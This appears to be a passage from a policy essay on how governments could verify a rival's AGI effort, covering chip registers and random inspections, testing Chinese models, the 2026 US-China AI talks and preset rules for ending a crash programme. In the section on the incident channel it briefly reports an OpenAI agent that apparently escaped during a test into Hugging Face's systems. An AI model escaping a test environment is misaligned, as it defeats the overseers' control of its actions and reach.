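A uranium enrichment plant has few other uses, so an inspector who finds one learns a good deal about its owner's plans. The chips in a data centre can be used either to train a new model or to run existing ones for customers. Finding a data centre therefore shows that a country could train a powerful model, but not that it is trying to.

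The product is also much easier to hide. Germany's Belgian uranium weighed more than 1,000 tons. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. If a government copied a model to a second site, inspectors at the first site would have no way of knowing.

At Haigerloch, specialists could measure the reactor and calculate that it was too small to sustain a chain reaction. No similar calculation is possible for AGI, because nobody knows how much computing it needs. The computing required for a given level of ability also falls as methods improve, whereas the amount of uranium-235 in a bomb of a given design stays the same. An inspector who found only modest data centres could conclude that China was not training the largest kind of model known today, but could not rule out that it had found a way to build AGI with less computing.

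Even a direct test can mislead, because a model may do badly if the testers use it poorly or if its developer has removed an ability from the public version, as Moonshot did with exploits. One of Belfield's readers suggested that claims of superiority may be harder to verify for software than for weapons, which would make mistaken races more likely. That seems right for secret systems, but published models are easier to check than any weapon because outsiders can run them.

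### Inspections under an agreement

If both governments agreed to inspections, they could learn much more. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system in which each advanced chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it had produced the model in those records. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

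Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a secret run uses a fraction f of the chips on the register, and they examine k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one that took part is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and the run described earlier uses 290,000 of them. Inspectors who examined nine chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the run. A government could try to hide the run by using only 10,000 chips. Inspectors would then have to examine about 300 for the same chance, but the run would take eight years.

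The calculation is reliable only if the register is complete and the records have not been falsified. Inspectors cannot find smuggled chips by examining registered ones. A government might also learn to alter the records, and both countries would worry that inspectors could steal commercial or military secrets.

An agreement of this kind could test the claim about which the least is known. For example, two governments might each declare that no single project was using more than a fifth of their country's advanced chips. Inspectors could check that without settling what counts as AGI or which country is ahead, and a true declaration would be strong evidence against a crash programme. A government could still exceed the limit later, so the evidence would hold only while inspections continued.

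### Testing Chinese models while they are available

Current tests depend on Chinese companies publishing their models. In some ways this is better access than Alsos had, since anyone with the hardware can repeat a test and access doesn't depend on military capture. But the Strasbourg letters were valuable because they revealed work in progress, whereas a published model is a finished product. The AI equivalent of the letters would be a laboratory's internal messages, which no public test can replace.

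Outside testers could also lose access to Chinese models. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, while the American government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese ones. If the best Chinese models became private, testers would lose their main evidence about how far behind China was.

If China closed its models, Americans who already believe in a race would probably take this as proof of one. It would be some evidence, because a government that expected a decisive advantage would want to keep its models at home. But China might also close them to make more money, to keep them from criminals, or to answer American restrictions. Letting foreign testing institutes keep using the models under supervision would preserve most of the evidence at little commercial cost. American limits on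 Chinese models should likewise allow for testing, because blocking it would weaken the United States' own intelligence.

### The talks of 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start talks about AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. The centre had been working on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, since 2019, so the governments could draw on some earlier unofficial contact.

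Officials from the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage technical and security risks. China seemed to see the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued that the new talks should stay modest. They wanted the governments to share good technical practice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to send technical experts along with senior officials, partly because the Geneva meeting had stalled. A similar pairing made Pash and Goudsmit effective. MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave export controls and open-source policy off the agenda. This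 might keep the talks going, but it would make it harder to discuss chips, the best evidence of how large China's effort is.

Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on 4 September that the United States wanted to discuss cooperation with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the Americans to shape many of the proposed topics.

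After the leaders' summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

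Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". He added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The comparison also suggests the channel's limits, because a hotline could help leaders avoid an accidental war, but it did not show either of them how many missiles the other had.

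An incident report might still reveal something about a rival's programme. The Tsinghua commentary mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If the American government reported such a case to Beijing, Chinese officials would learn what the agent could do and how well its developer controlled it. Each government would therefore be tempted to report as little as possible unless the two had already agreed on what a report must contain.

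The two governments planned their next exchange for November. Nothing they announced in September would let either inspect the other's AI work. The talks could still lead to inspections, because technical staff who meet regularly can work out what each side would be willing to show.

### Outside review of the intelligence

An independent group could check the conclusions of officials who have an interest in the answer. Husted and Warner's bill is a step towards this, but the government itself would still write the report the bill would require. Outsiders could also correct mistakes. A reader of Belfield's essay said that some people think secrecy helps explain why intelligence analysts have done worse than expected in forecasting tournaments, since fewer people can correct their mistakes.

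The missile gap shows that outsiders are not automatically more sceptical. The Gaither panel was made up of outside experts, and its report helped spread the alarm in 1957. The missile experts of August 1959 did better because they could compare the number of Soviet tests with their own earlier forecast.

Choosing reviewers for their opinions can make matters worse. In 1976 the CIA gave its secret files to a group of outside experts known as Team B, most of whom already thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. They found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one in secret. A review of evidence about China would need members with different starting views, and each should write down beforehand what result would lower their estimate.

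The reviewers would also need to see the raw material. Groves, Pash and Bush all relied on Goudsmit's reading of the letters. If a second physicist had read them independently and agreed with him, the conclusion would have been better supported, but one more person would have known the secret.

### Deciding in advance what would end a sprint

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise covers a company that is losing a race to someone it trusts, but not one that learns its feared competitor doesn't exist.

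Companies can also rewrite their own commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A government could bind itself more firmly by putting the condition into law, but even that may not be enough. In 1985 Congress made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this until 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. For most of that time they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bush refused to certify it in 1990, after those forces had left. The law did eventually stop the aid, but for years it relied on presidents who wanted the aid to continue to judge the evidence.

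A better rule for an AI crash programme would name a different judge and state which claim about the rival justified the programme, when the judge would review that claim, and how much doubt would end the programme. In the invented example used earlier, where racing itself brought a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the programme was worth continuing only while the chance of a rival programme stayed above 11 per cent. Three independent negative reports brought that chance below the threshold. An official who had accepted the threshold beforehand would find it harder to lower it to 1 per cent after the third report.

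The government might have another reason to continue by then, as the United States did in 1945. The rule should allow for that, but end the programme's funding unless someone persuades Congress that the new reason justifies it. This would prevent a programme built to counter one danger from being used for another purpose without a decision to do so.

A rival that knew the rule could hide its work and wait for the other side to stop, so the rule would have to allow a restart if new evidence appeared. Restarting an AI project would be easier than restarting the Manhattan Project would have been, because the chips and most of the staff could do ordinary commercial work in the meantime.
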